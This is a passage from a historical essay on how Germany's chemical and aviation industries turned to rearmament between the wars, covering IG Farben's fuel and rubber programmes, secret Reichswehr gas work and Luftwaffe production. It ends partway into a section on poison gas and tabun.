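The fuel project did more than the dye business to tie IG Farben to the state. Engineers at Leuna used high pressure to turn coal into petrol, drawing on much of the same expertise they used to make ammonia. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel, and the company kept losing money on it. By late 1932 its managers were sounding out the Nazi party about support, a year before they signed a fuel contract with Hitler's government.

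The company had not been an ally of the Nazis before that. Nazi propaganda attacked it as a tool of "international Jewish" finance, and several of its directors and leading scientists were Jewish. Bosch supported a liberal party. BASF reports that IG Farben made a small donation to the Nazis in 1932 and large ones from 1933, but calls it a myth that the company brought Hitler to power.

There is little sign that IG Farben ran a secret gas programme in these years, and it did not need one to remain militarily useful. It kept making chlorine, intermediates and acids because customers bought them, and it employed many chemists to find new products. Like the wind tunnel at Göttingen, its laboratories could preserve skills useful in war without doing any military work.

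### The Reichswehr's gas work

The Reichswehr wanted gas research and went to Haber and small contractors for it. Near the end of the war, Haber had begun using poison gas against insects in mills and granaries. The historian Margit Szöllösi-Janze, writing in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, shows how he used this work as cover after the armistice. He moved a department of his institute to a government research centre for agriculture and forestry, where it could pass as a zoology laboratory. The Reichswehr secretly paid its running costs, and the staff tested gases for both military use and pest control. An Allied inspector would have found scientists doing real pest-control research.

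For gas production, the Reichswehr relied on Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemist who had served in the wartime gas programme and then helped dispose of leftover stocks at Breloh, a former gas depot in northern Germany. *Chemische Fabrik Stoltzenberg*, a history of his company, dates the firm's projects with the Reichswehr to 1922–1926. In one, Stoltzenberg helped the Spanish government build a poison gas plant near Madrid. Spain used mustard gas against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s. The Reichswehr could learn from such a project without producing gas in Germany.

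Its most ambitious plan was in the Soviet Union. In 1923 German and Soviet representatives agreed to set up a joint company, Bersol, with a gas works near Samara on the Volga that Stoltzenberg would equip. The venture failed for some of the same reasons as the Junkers aircraft factory at Fili. It was short of money, the site was difficult, and the works did not produce what the contract promised. The Reichswehr dropped Stoltzenberg soon afterwards.

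The two armies then turned from production to testing. From 1928 to 1933, German and Soviet specialists tested gas weapons and protective equipment at Tomka, a secret range near the lower Volga. Like Lipetsk for flying, Tomka gave a small group of Germans practical experience that they could not get legally at home, but it did not give Germany a stock of weapons.

These failures count against LeFebure's picture of an industry that could start producing gas almost unnoticed. The Reichswehr had money, a willing host country and no inspectors on the Volga, and it still could not get a working gas factory from a small contractor. LeFebure was right that a large dye industry made conversion easy, but the skill and equipment were in the large firms, and the Reichswehr could not reproduce them cheaply elsewhere.

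### The accident at Hamburg

On Sunday 20 May 1928 the top blew off a tank of phosgene at Stoltzenberg's works in Hamburg. Phosgene is used to make dyes, and both sides had used it as a poison gas in the war. The cloud drifted south over the city. The Spectator (1928) reported eleven deaths by the end of that week and about 250 people in hospital. *Hamburg's Deserted Streets*, a news report from Berlin two days after the accident, described men in gas helmets patrolling empty streets.

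People at the time disagreed about where the gas had come from. Officials denied knowing that it existed, according to *Hamburg's Deserted Streets*, while others alleged that Germany had it made in Russia as an emergency reserve during the Ruhr occupation. A history by the Hamburg Red Cross, *Notizen zur Hamburger Rotkreuzgeschichte* (2022), says that it was left over from the war. This is more likely, since Stoltzenberg had worked with old stocks at Breloh. *A Suffocating Nature* (Johnson, 2013), a dissertation on gas warfare and the environment, attributes the disaster partly to German leaders' wish to continue chemical weapons research.

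It was also unclear whether the tank was illegal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas in war but not making or storing it. The Versailles treaty did ban making it in Germany, yet dye firms needed phosgene for ordinary products. *Poison Gas* (Wairarapa Age, 1928) reported a semi-official German statement that German law allowed specially licensed factories to make it and that an inquiry would establish whether the Hamburg gas had complied with that law.

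Some people suggested that the League of Nations should investigate. With the control commissions gone since the year before, only the League could have done so, under Article 213, but it did not. The public learned of the tank only after a fatal accident, which supports LeFebure's doubts about inspection. But a few tanks of phosgene in a harbour district, though dangerous to Hamburg, were not much of a threat to the French army.

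### Chemical capacity in 1932

By 1932 Germany had more than enough ammonia for a war. *Fertilisers and Nitric Acid*, part of an Allied report on Leuna, puts the capacity of the ammonium sulphate plant there at 500 tons of nitrogen a day until 1935. At full output, this one product line would have made 182,500 tons a year, about four-fifths of the nitrogen Germany had used in 1913. The Depression had left much of the industry's capacity idle, so a government could increase production without building new ammonia plants.

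Germany also had large supplies of chlorine and coal-tar intermediates, and thousands of industrial chemists. IG Farben had a petrol process that worked but lost money. The staff of Haber's former department and the men who had been to Tomka knew a lot about gas and how to protect troops from it.

The later stages of production were mostly missing. Germany had no large works making mustard gas, no depots ready to fill gas shells in quantity, and no significant stock of gas weapons. It could legally make only as much military explosive as an army of 100,000 men required. The dye works that had made TNT in 1918 had gone back to civilian products, and Germany would have to build or re-equip explosives plants before it could turn its surplus ammonia into ammunition for a large army.

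## How fast did civil aviation become an air force?

In the spring of 1932 the Reichswehr adopted a five-year armament programme that included aircraft for the first time. It set aside 110 million Reichsmarks for 150 of them: 78 reconnaissance aircraft, 54 fighters and 18 bombers. The programme was due to end in March 1938. In 1934 Hitler's government adopted a plan for 17,015 aircraft with the same end date, at an estimated cost of 10.5 billion Reichsmarks. Both plans relied on largely the same few firms, which had about 4,000 workers between them when Hitler took office.

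### The programmes of 1933 and 1934

Göring became commissioner for aviation on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, and Milch left Lufthansa to be his deputy. In May their office became an air ministry in charge of both civil and military flying. It also took over the base at Lipetsk and the military courses hidden in the civilian flying schools. At the start of June it had only 76 serving and retired officers.

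Milch wanted 1,000 aircraft in the first round of orders. His planners found that the industry could barely build that many and that most would have to be trainers, according to Williamson Murray's history *The Luftwaffe*, on ibiblio. At the end of June, Göring and the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, settled on about 600 aircraft in 51 squadrons by the autumn of 1935. Of these squadrons, 27 were to fly bombers. Weapons and Warfare recounts that Milch's order of 12 July attached the first squadrons to civil aviation organisations wherever possible to keep them secret.

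The plan for 17,015 aircraft followed in July 1934. Only 6,671 of them were combat aircraft, because the ministry thought its main task for the next few years was training. Hitler wanted more, but Milch talked him out of it by arguing that the extra aircraft would soon be obsolete. By the end of December the firms had delivered 1,959 aircraft, 6 per cent fewer than planned.

### Output, workers and strength

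The production figures below come from HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, which takes them from the American survey of wartime bombing. The figures for workers and for strength up to 1935 come from Weapons and Warfare, and the later strength figures come from German air ministry records that HyperWar reproduces. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Year | Aircraft built | Share that were not combat types | Workers in airframe and engine firms | Combat aircraft ready or in front-line units |
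|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 368 | 100% | 4,000 (January) | – |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 57% | 16,870 (start of year) | About 600 (December) |
| 1935 | 3,183 | 43% | 59,600 (April) | About 800 (March) |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 51% | 110,600 (April) | – |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 53% | 167,200 (April) | – |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 36% | 204,100 (October) | 2,847 (August) |
| 1939 | 8,295 | 43% | – | 3,609 (September) |

The third column slightly overstates the share of trainers because the non-combat aircraft included transports. The 1937 total is 90 higher than the sum of its two parts, probably because of a copying error.

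Sources disagree more about the Luftwaffe's strength. For 1935, the RAF Museum gives over 1,800 aircraft of all types, while Weapons and Warfare gives about 2,500, of which 800 could have fought. The higher figure is more plausible for March 1935, when Germany announced the Luftwaffe, because factories had built more than 2,300 aircraft by the end of 1934. For September 1939, the air ministry counted 3,609 aircraft without transports and 4,161 with them. Weapons and Warfare gives 4,093 front-line aircraft, which probably includes transports.

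The number of aircraft built stalled in 1937 and 1938, but this understates the industry's growth. Output of combat aircraft rose by almost a third in 1938, while output of other types fell by more than a third. The new bombers were also much bigger and more complicated than the trainers and biplanes of 1934. The industry had about 11 workers for each aircraft it built in 1933 and about 39 in 1938.

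### Secret credit

Milch's programmes needed far more money than the published budget could hide. In June 1933 Hjalmar Schacht, president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, explained to ministers how the government could borrow it through a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo. An aircraft maker that filled an order received a Mefo bill, a promise to pay in three months. Because the government guaranteed the bill, the maker could exchange it for cash at the Reichsbank or deposit it at a commercial bank. The government then put off repayment, often for as long as five years, and kept all of this debt out of the official accounts.

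*Clear for Takeoff?* (Chambon, 2025), a master's thesis on rearmament and unemployment, uses estimates that include the hidden borrowing. By these estimates, spending on military aviation rose from 43 million Reichsmarks in 1932 to about 2 billion in 1936, and Mefo bills paid for about 60 per cent of it. HistClo gives 980 million for 1936, but that covers only aircraft projects, not airfields, barracks or wages.

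The Depression made the money go further, because firms could hire from millions of unemployed people. Chambon finds that unemployment fell by about 3 percentage points more in districts with at least one air force supplier than in districts with none. By 1936 Germany was close to full employment, and firms had to compete with other industries for workers to keep growing.

### Factories for series production

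Before 1933 Junkers could build at most 18 Ju 52s a year at Dessau, even if it built nothing else. In August 1933 Milch told Klaus Junkers, the founder's son, that the ministry wanted 179 in 1934 alone. The new government had already pushed Hugo Junkers out. Weapons and Warfare attributes this to a mix of personal, political and financial motives, so the aim was not simply mass production, but his removal did eliminate an owner who might have resisted it.

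Heinrich Koppenberg, a Junkers director, reorganised the work so that small firms made the parts under Junkers's supervision and Junkers did only the final assembly, at Dessau. Series production of the Ju 52 began around the end of 1933. The arrangement also got rival manufacturers used to sharing work, and the ministry soon had them building one another's designs under licence. Between 1933 and 1945 other firms built 17,552 Junkers aircraft this way.

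Long production runs saved labour as well. Wolfram von Richthofen, who later ran aircraft development at the ministry, had shown in a doctoral thesis of 1929 that German firms needed fewer hours per ton of aircraft as they built more. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, report that his findings became the basis for production planning from 1933. A simple version of the relation is

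$$h_n = h_1 n^{-b}$$

where *h<sub>n</sub>* is the labour needed for the *n*th aircraft of a type and *b* measures how quickly the workforce learns. Suppose that each doubling of the total built cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth, a common rule of thumb for aircraft factories. Then *b* is about 0.32, and the 450th aircraft takes a little over a third as much labour as the 18th. Luft Hansa's fleet of 1926 had averaged nine aircraft per model, so civilian orders had given the manufacturers little chance to learn in this way.

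The ministry also needed new factories. In June 1933 it sent Colonel Albert Kesselring to persuade Ernst Heinkel to build one near Rostock that would start with 3,000 workers, three-quarters as many as the whole industry had employed that January. Chambon counts 30 plants on the government's confidential list of air force suppliers in 1933 and 88 in 1938. The workforce grew about fiftyfold over roughly the same period, so most of the growth must have come from larger plants. By the later 1930s the government owned at least part of several manufacturers, including Junkers, Heinkel and Arado.

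In the autumn of 1935 the ministry tested how quickly a factory could move to war production. Arado raised output at its Brandenburg plant from 20 aircraft a month to 120 in eighteen weeks. It tripled the workforce and nearly doubled the size of the factory. The trial also exposed shortages of raw materials and machine tools that the ministry could not solve alone. The increase was fast, but the plant already made military aircraft and the trial followed almost three years of heavy state spending, so it does not show how fast a civilian factory could have converted in 1932.

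### Airline crews and army officers

The army and navy supplied most of the first officers. By October 1933 they had transferred 228, along with about 1,600 other men, and Blomberg insisted that the new service get "the best of the best". Some of the most important officers learned to fly only after they had transferred, including Kesselring and Walther Wever, who led the air staff until he died in a crash in 1936. The Reichswehr also had a small group of flying officers, 116 of whom eventually became Luftwaffe generals.

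Many young civilian pilots joined the air force as officers early in 1934. Murray thinks that Lufthansa's experience of navigation, long-distance flying and instrument flying clearly helped the Luftwaffe, but that the airline could not be turned directly into a military force. Its crews were probably more useful as teachers than as bomber crews. If 100 of its roughly 300 pilots had each taught six pupils a year, they could have trained 600 men annually, about as many airmen as Germany had in January 1933. It is unclear how many pilots actually taught, and Lufthansa still needed pilots for its own flights. They also could not teach bombing or air combat, so the men from Lipetsk and veterans of the last war had to teach those subjects.

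The Luftwaffe's officer corps grew from 1,100 in the spring of 1935 to more than 15,000 in August 1939. Murray argues that it grew too fast to develop the cohesion or competence of the army's officer corps. The Luftwaffe became good at operations and technical work, but few of its leaders understood long-term strategy.

### The Ju 52 as a bomber

The Ju 52 is the best example of an airliner that Germany turned into a bomber. Junkers flew a single-engined version in October 1930. The three-engined airliner followed in May 1932, according to Warbirds Resource Group, an aviation history site. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Junkers Ju 52*, however, dates the transport's first flight to April 1931. Airlines were already flying the aircraft when Milch placed his order, so Junkers did not have to design a new airframe.

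Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Ju 52* describes how Junkers turned the airliner into a bomber. The company added two bomb bays that could hold up to 1,500 kg of bombs, a machine gun in an open position on top of the fuselage, and another in a "dustbin" underneath, which the crew lowered with a hand winch. The bomber had a crew of four. The airliner could carry 17 passengers, who would weigh about 1,275 kg at 75 kg each, or close to 1,500 kg with luggage. The aircraft could therefore easily carry the weight of the bombs, and most of the work went into holding and releasing them and defending the aircraft.

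The dates are less clear. Warbirds Resource Group puts the Ju 52 bomber's first flight in October 1934. Yet the Luftwaffe's units had 270 bombers by the end of that year, all Ju 52s or Dornier Do 11s, and Junkers could hardly have supplied its share in under three months. The October date may belong to a later version, or the first aircraft may have reached their units before being fully equipped. Either way, the Luftwaffe had a Ju 52 bomber force, at least in name, about sixteen months after Milch told Junkers of the order. According to Warbirds Resource Group, it received 450 Ju 52 bombers in 1934 and 1935.

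These were new aircraft built as bombers, not airliners taken from Lufthansa's fleet. Groves had warned in 1919 that Germany could convert its existing Gothas within a day. In 1934 the useful civilian assets were a proven design and a factory with experience building it. Counting the aircraft on German airfields would have revealed little about either.

The ministry knew the Ju 52 was a poor bomber when it bought it. According to Weapons and Warfare, Richthofen defended the policy in August 1934 by arguing that a mediocre aircraft at once was better for the Luftwaffe than nothing. The Ju 52 was slow and weakly armed, and its third engine filled the nose, where a purpose-built bomber could have put a bomb-aimer. Dornier had designed the Do 11 as a bomber from the start, but it was not a good alternative, and the ministry regarded both types as obsolete by the end of 1934. Buying them still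 gave crews something to train on and factories a reason to expand.

In the Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936, Ju 52s helped carry General Franco's troops from Morocco to Spain and then flew as bombers. Murray writes that the type quickly showed its limitations as a bomber. Soviet fighters had arrived on the other side and outclassed the German He 51 biplanes that were supposed to protect the bombers. By 1937 Germany was sending the He 111 and Do 17 to Spain instead, and it re-equipped its bomber units at home that year. The Ju 52 had been a front-line bomber for about three years. It then served as the Luftwaffe's main transport aircraft throughout the Second World War, much the same job Junkers had designed it for.

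### The He 111 and Do 17

The He 111 and Do 17 probably should not count as converted civil aircraft. Each had a civilian version or was presented as a civilian aircraft, but by 1934 the air ministry was developing both as bombers. Murray adds that bomber crews were so unhappy with the Ju 52 that the ministry rushed both types, and the similar Ju 86, into production before it had finished evaluating them. He judges the Ju 86 almost useless and the He 111 the most promising of the three.

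The ministry began this work in 1933 or 1934, and the new bombers replaced the old ones in 1937. An ordinary military aircraft developed in a hurry would have taken about as long. If either type began as a genuine airliner or mailplane, its civilian origin does not seem to have saved much time. Experience probably mattered more, since Heinkel and Dornier had kept their design teams together through the 1920s.

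### How long did it take?

Germany nominally had an air force of about 2,500 aircraft by March 1935, a little over two years after Hitler took office. Only about a third could have been used in combat, and most of those were biplanes or Ju 52s. The force was still large enough for Germany to announce a new service and to alarm people abroad.

Building a force that could seriously threaten a major neighbour took longer. After a war game in April 1936, the Luftwaffe's staff concluded that it was still inferior to the French air force. The Luftwaffe could probably have bombed Prague or Warsaw that year, but it had no modern bombers and few trained crews, so it could not have kept up the attacks for long. Murray thinks the Luftwaffe began to realise its potential only in 1938.

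Even then the Luftwaffe was not ready for a large war. On 1 August 1938, as Hitler prepared to invade Czechoslovakia, only 49 per cent of its bombers and 70 per cent of its fighters were fit to fly. Fully trained crews were even scarcer. The Luftwaffe had only 378 of the 1,409 it planned for its bombers, with another 411 partly trained, and 537 of the 938 it planned for its fighters. Supply depots held spare engines equal to only 4 or 5 per cent of those in service, because Göring preferred to build new front-line aircraft that would impress Hitler. By late September more of the Luftwaffe's aircraft were fit to fly, but only after it had drastically cut flying and training.

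By September 1939, six years and seven months after Hitler became chancellor, the Luftwaffe had solved many of these problems and could support the army in a major land campaign. It still could not wage a long bombing campaign against Britain. General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have had to carry out the bombing, said in May 1939 that he would not have a single air division fully trained and ready for the task that summer.

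Training crews took longer than supplying aircraft. The Ju 52 bomber reached its units in sixteen months, but four years later barely a quarter of the planned bomber crews were fully trained.

### Inherited capacity and new investment

A rough calculation helps separate what Germany had in 1933 from what it built afterwards. If the factories of 1933 had gone on making 368 aircraft a year, they would have accounted for 19 per cent of output in 1934, 12 per cent in 1935 and 4 per cent in 1939. From 1933 to 1939 they would have made about 2,600 of nearly 29,800 aircraft, or 9 per cent.

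Counting workers gives a similar result. The 4,000 workers employed in January 1933 were equal to about a quarter of the workforce a year later, 7 per cent in April 1935 and 2 per cent in October 1938. Both methods leave out the idle capacity that the Depression had created. But even if the old factories could have doubled their output without new investment, they would have made less than a fifth of the aircraft.

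By this measure, new investment produced at least four-fifths of the air force's aircraft, but the calculation leaves out designs. The 450 Ju 52 bombers made up about 17 per cent of the combat aircraft that Germany built in 1934 and 1935, and nearly all the others were designed by firms that had survived the 1920s. The new factories needed designs to build from, and the inherited engineers supplied almost all of them.

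That inheritance was weak in aircraft engines, which only Junkers had kept developing throughout the 1920s. In September 1934 Richthofen asked manufacturers to develop new engines in two years instead of five or six, but they could not. State money had quickly enlarged the airframe factories, but it did much less for engines. In 1936 the ministry gave up two four-engined bombers, the Do 19 and Ju 89. Murray attributes this to the lack of a suitable German engine, while Weapons and Warfare describes the reasons as uncertain.

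### Tanks and submarines

Germany also rebuilt its tank and submarine forces, and neither had a civilian industry like the airlines behind it. Both forces barely existed before 1933. In the spring of 1931 the army had ten tanks, all still in testing, and the navy had no submarines.

| Weapon | How Germany kept up its knowledge before 1933 | First series deliveries | Position in September 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
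| Aircraft | Civil airlines and manufacturers; Lipetsk | 1934 | About 3,600 front-line aircraft, mostly modern |
| Tanks | A few prototypes; a secret school at Kazan in the Soviet Union | 1934 | More than 3,000, but only about 300 of the newer Panzer III and IV |
| Submarines | A German-run design office in the Netherlands, which worked for foreign navies | 1935 | 57, about half of them small coastal boats |

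The army got its first light tanks in 1934 and formed three armoured divisions in October 1935. The navy put its first new submarine into service in June 1935, days after Britain had agreed to let Germany build them. The navy could move so quickly because it had secretly gathered parts beforehand. A small office abroad or a few prototypes could therefore be enough to preserve Germany's ability to design a weapon, even without a civilian version of it.

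The comparison still suggests that civil aviation gave the Luftwaffe a head start. At the end of 1934 the Luftwaffe had several hundred combat aircraft, while the army was only beginning to receive tanks and the navy had no submarines. But tanks and submarines also had some civilian support, since Germany had tractor makers, steelworks and shipyards. Some of the Luftwaffe's lead must have come from its political priority. Göring's influence won it money and raw materials, while the navy preferred to spend on surface ships and Germany waited for British consent before it launched a submarine.

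### What mattered most

Money and the decision to spend it explain most of the growth. The airline, the design teams and the Lipetsk pilots all existed in 1932, when the Reichswehr hoped for 150 aircraft in five years. By the end of 1934 the factories had delivered thirteen times as many. Civil aviation had not changed enough to explain the difference.

A constant shortage of foreign currency also limited production, because Germany had to import most of its raw materials apart from coal. In January 1939 Hitler announced cuts to the armed forces' allocations, including 47 per cent of their aluminium and 30 per cent of their steel. That year the industry built 4,733 combat aircraft, compared with 7,095 in one of the ministry's plans. Poor management added to the shortfall. Ernst Udet, a famous stunt pilot whom Göring had put in charge of technical development, had 26 departments reporting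 directly to him and knew little about how to run them.

Civil aviation helped most in the first two or three years, when the ministry needed designs it could put into production at once and managers who knew the industry. Milch was probably the airline's most valuable contribution, ahead of its aircraft. The army's trained officers were at least as important as the airline's pilots because, unlike the pilots, they could organise a large force.

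Without the surviving design teams, Germany could still have bought foreign licences and hired wartime engineers, as it did for some of its engines. Judging by how long the Ju 52 and the new engines took to develop, the lack of these teams might have delayed the Luftwaffe by two or three years, though this is a guess. Such a delay would have mattered because British aircraft production was close to Germany's by the spring of 1939 and overtook it in 1940.

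## How fast did the chemical industry turn to war production?

IG Farben's annual investment in plants for strategic materials such as nitrogen, fuel, rubber, light metals and explosives rose about 46-fold, from 4.9 million Reichsmarks in 1932 to 225 million in 1938. Both figures come from US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the judgment in the case against the company's executives. Most of the judgment's detail on rearmament is in a separate opinion by Judge Paul Hebert, who relied heavily on prosecution exhibits, though many of these were the company's own papers.

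The speed of conversion varied widely between products. The Leuna works roughly trebled their petrol output within about two years of a state order, but synthetic rubber did not replace most of Germany's imports until after the war began.

### Explosives and incendiaries

Germany had more than enough ammonia in 1933 but few plants that could turn it into ammunition. Hebert dates the planned expansion of military explosives production to 1934. Montan, a state-owned company, usually built the factories and leased them to private explosives firms, most often subsidiaries of IG Farben. Montan eventually had 37 chemical works, and IG Farben and its subsidiaries built and ran 36 of them. A witness put their value at 1.2 billion Reichsmarks.

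The government had to pay for new nitric acid plants because civilian customers did not need the extra output. In 1934 IG Farben judged that the existing plants could meet peacetime demand, and it would not spend its own money on more. The government then expanded production through another company, Wifo, and IG Farben ran the new plants.

By 1939 Germany had stockpiled about 187,000 tons of gunpowder, the propellant that drives shells and bullets. If the stock grew evenly from 1934 to 1938, the factories added about 3,100 tons a month to it. The armed forces used an average of 3,000 tons a month in 1940 and 5,000 in 1941, so the stock alone could have lasted more than three years at the higher rate. Yet in 1938 the government still worried about a shortage, probably because its planners expected to use explosives on the scale of the First World War.

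In the First World War, Bayer converted dye equipment to make TNT in only six weeks. Germany did not convert its dye works this way in the 1930s, because it wanted them to keep earning foreign currency and wanted new plants that were harder to bomb. According to the 1943 minutes of an IG Farben committee, the company set up large new works from 1935 onwards partly to avoid expanding its old ones in the west. The five years to 1939 were therefore the time Germany took to build a separate explosives industry in peacetime, and it could have made some explosives much sooner in an emergency.

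The fertiliser plants also remained a reserve for war production. In July 1938 Carl Krauch, an IG Farben director who worked for Göring, pointed out that fertiliser exports would fall as soon as Germany mobilised. The nitrogen this freed would become "the backbone" of the country's supply of nitric acid and ammonium nitrate. Switching it to military use would take little longer than redirecting trains.

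Magnesium, a light metal used in aircraft and incendiary bombs, shows how quickly IG Farben could build when the state paid. The company made only 600 tons in 1930. In 1933 the air ministry ordered a plant for 12,000 tons a year at Aken, on the Elbe, and part of it was working in 1934. The air force flew over the site to test its camouflage and had the company change the plans until the air force was satisfied. By about the summer of 1935 workers were packing magnesium tubes for incendiary bombs into boxes labelled "textile shells". Ernst Struss, a senior official of the company, recalled that everybody laughed at the name. In Aken's first two years, at least 90 per cent of the magnesium from Aken and an older plant at Bitterfeld went into these tubes.

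A second magnesium plant, at Stassfurt, took from 1934 to 1938 to build. The air force lent the company 44 million Reichsmarks for the two plants and paid well above cost for the metal so the company could repay the loan from the extra profit.

### The fuel contract

Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol. Hydrogenation turns coal into petrol by adding hydrogen at 400 to 600°C and 200 to 700 times normal air pressure, with a catalyst to speed the reaction. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, traces three of the necessary skills to earlier work on ammonia: making cheap hydrogen from coal, running a factory at high pressure, and using catalysts. Leuna began making petrol in 1927.

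The project lost a great deal of money. IG Farben had started it expecting oil to become scarce, but oil became very cheap in the Depression. The government helped in April 1930 by raising the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 Reichsmarks a ton, according to GlobalSpec's *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*. The company still held Leuna's output at about 100,000 tons a year. One of its witnesses at Nuremberg testified that it feared technical trouble and higher costs if it made more, according to a transcript reproduced by the Mazal Library.

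At the trial, a prosecutor put the losses before December 1933 at more than 300 million Reichsmarks. Heinrich Bütefisch, one of the managers responsible for fuel at Leuna, disputed this under cross-examination, according to the transcript at the Mazal Library. He said the figure included about 150 million for experiments, and that the company had received 150 million for its patents and know-how. Much of that income probably came from Standard Oil of New Jersey, which Krammer says agreed to pay $30 million in shares, or about 126 million Reichsmarks. Even on Bütefisch's figures, the company had sunk 150 million into a product it could not sell at a profit without help.

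IG Farben sought help for its synthetic fuel from more than one government. In 1932, after the Nazi press attacked synthetic fuel, Bütefisch and a colleague visited Hitler, who promised his support. But Krammer reports that the company also negotiated with Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, for a guarantee against losses. It would probably have accepted such a guarantee from any government.

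IG Farben and the economics ministry signed the fuel contract on 14 December 1933. Krammer dates it to 1934, but the trial documents give the exact day. The company agreed to expand Leuna to 350,000 tons a year by the end of 1935. In return, the government guaranteed it a price and a market for ten years. In simplified form, the yearly payment from the state to the company was

$$T = (p_g - p_m)\,q$$

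where *p<sub>g</sub>* is the guaranteed price, which covered the company's costs and an agreed profit, *p<sub>m</sub>* is the market price, and *q* is the amount sold. If the market price rose above the guaranteed one, *T* became negative and the company had to pay the state.

Bütefisch testified that IG Farben had received about 6 million Reichsmarks under the contract and paid back 91 million. The guarantee cost the treasury almost nothing because the government was also raising the price of imported petrol, so German motorists paid for much of the programme. By December 1936 the import duty was 270.90 Reichsmarks a ton, or 27 pfennigs a kilogram. In *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee, 1946), a record of his interrogation after the war, Bütefisch put the cost of making petrol by hydrogenation at 24 to 25 pfennigs a kilogram. If his memory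 was right, importers paid more in duty than IG Farben spent on making the same amount of petrol.

The results at Leuna came quickly. An official report on war preparations, apparently from 1934 and quoted in the trial records at the Mazal Library, described the increase from 100,000 to 300,000 tons as "actually" achieved, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether this referred to output or construction. Bütefisch told his British interrogators that Leuna had reached 300,000 tons without any new plant. A week earlier he had told them that it made 300,000 tons from the start, so his memory is unreliable. But if he was right about the plant, much of Leuna's capacity had been idle for lack of a buyer, and signing an agreement was enough to bring it into use.

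Leuna could not supply a large air force and army by itself. In September 1934 the economics ministry forced the main brown-coal companies into a combine called Brabag, which had to build more fuel plants at the companies' expense. Its first plant, at Böhlen near Leipzig, began production in 1936.

### The Four Year Plan and Carl Krauch

Hitler announced the Four Year Plan in September 1936 as a programme for jobs and economic independence. He put Göring in charge of the plan. In a secret memorandum that summer, Hitler had demanded that the German economy be ready for war within four years.

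Göring wanted to raise Germany's output of fuel, including natural oil, from 1.4 million tons in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940. He planned ten more hydrogenation plants at a cost of 1,150 million Reichsmarks. He favoured hydrogenation over the rival Fischer-Tropsch process, which turns coal into gas and then into liquid fuel, because only hydrogenation gave good aviation petrol. Private companies had to raise 574 million of this cost. According to Krammer's breakdown, nearly all of their share came from their own funds, banks, shares and bonds, and only 12 million from government credits. Investors could expect fuel plants, unlike gunpowder factories with their single customer, to sell petrol to civilians for years.

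Krauch had run the IG Farben division that made nitrogen and fuel. In 1936 he joined Göring's staff as head of research and development, where he was at first one of several department heads under an air force colonel. He kept his seat on IG Farben's managing board until 1940.

Krauch's influence grew after June 1938, when he disputed the production figures that Göring was using. The army had counted on more explosives than the supply of nitrogen and other raw materials would allow, and Krauch knew how much of these materials his company's plants could make. General Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces' high command, insisted that the figures were right, but Göring believed Krauch and asked him for new plans. Krauch's Karinhall Plan covered fuel, rubber, light metals, explosives and poison gas, and a separate Rush Plan sped up production of the last two. That summer Göring appointed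 him plenipotentiary for chemical production.

Krauch later told an interrogator he had feared that false figures would encourage Germany's leaders to go to war. This explanation suited him, but his correction did make the plans more realistic. The Karinhall Plan reduced the fuel target by 15 per cent. Output in 1940 still fell about 5 per cent short of the lower figure, mainly because steel, labour and private capital were scarce.

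When the war began in September 1939, Germany had fourteen synthetic fuel plants with a capacity of 1.47 million tons a year. Construction and expansion already under way would raise this to 4.64 million tons, so less than a third of the planned capacity was ready. Britain imported 12 million tons of fuel that year. By the most optimistic German estimate, Germany had enough petrol for 5.2 months of war and enough diesel for 3.2.

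Leuna's 100,000 tons in 1931 equalled 7 per cent of the 1939 capacity, and its 300,000 tons after the fuel contract equalled about 20 per cent. New construction accounted for the rest, a share similar to that in aircraft production. Hydrogenation plants made 3.4 million tons in 1943, ten years after the contract. GHDI, an online archive of German history, estimates that synthetic fuel met about half of Germany's petroleum needs from 1940 to 1944.

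### Synthetic rubber

IG Farben's synthetic rubber, called buna, also started from coal. The company could make it on a small scale when Hitler took power, but natural rubber from Asia was far cheaper, so Germany had a process and some experienced chemists but no synthetic rubber industry.

Company managers discussed buna with the army and the economics ministry from 1933 to 1935, and the army helped test the tyres. In 1935 the company founded a large works at Schkopau, near Leuna, and in 1938 another at Hüls, in the Ruhr. The state helped with subsidies and tax concessions. Hebert concluded that costs on this scale made sense only for military reasons, although Germany was also building motorways and wanted many more cars on them.

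The output figures below come from Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, which takes them from the American survey of wartime bombing. The shares are calculated from its figures for consumption in Germany and leave out recycled rubber.

| Year | Synthetic rubber made (tons) | Share of new rubber used in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 1939 | 22,000 | 15% |
| 1940 | 40,000 | 60% |
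| 1941 | 69,000 | 70% |
| 1942 | 98,000 | 73% |
| 1943 | 117,000 | 95% |

In 1939 Germany still imported most of its rubber and held only about two months' stock of natural rubber. Imports fell from 77,000 tons that year to 17,000 in 1940, and by the end of 1940 the stock was almost gone. Output of buna, a synthetic rubber, rose just fast enough to prevent a crisis. Hebert wrote that buna let Germany fight without foreign rubber, which was nearly true by 1943.

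The United States later moved much faster. It made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, the year Japan's attack threatened its supply of natural rubber from Asia, and over 700,000 tons in 1944. It had far more money, steel and oil than Germany, and it was already at war. German chemists had a useful lead in the science, but how long the German programme took depended at least as much on how many factories the government was willing and able to build.

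### Poison gas and the discovery of tabun

Germany's dye works made many of the ingredients of poison gas in 1933, but the country had no large plant for mustard gas. In July 1935 IG Farben agreed to give technical advice to Orgacid, a company set up to make mustard gas. Three years later the programme was far from complete. In August 1938 Krauch warned the Ludwigshafen works that it could not postpone its mustard gas buildings any further. In April 1939 he expected to reach the full target for explosives by the end of 1940, but the target for gas only by the middle of 1942.

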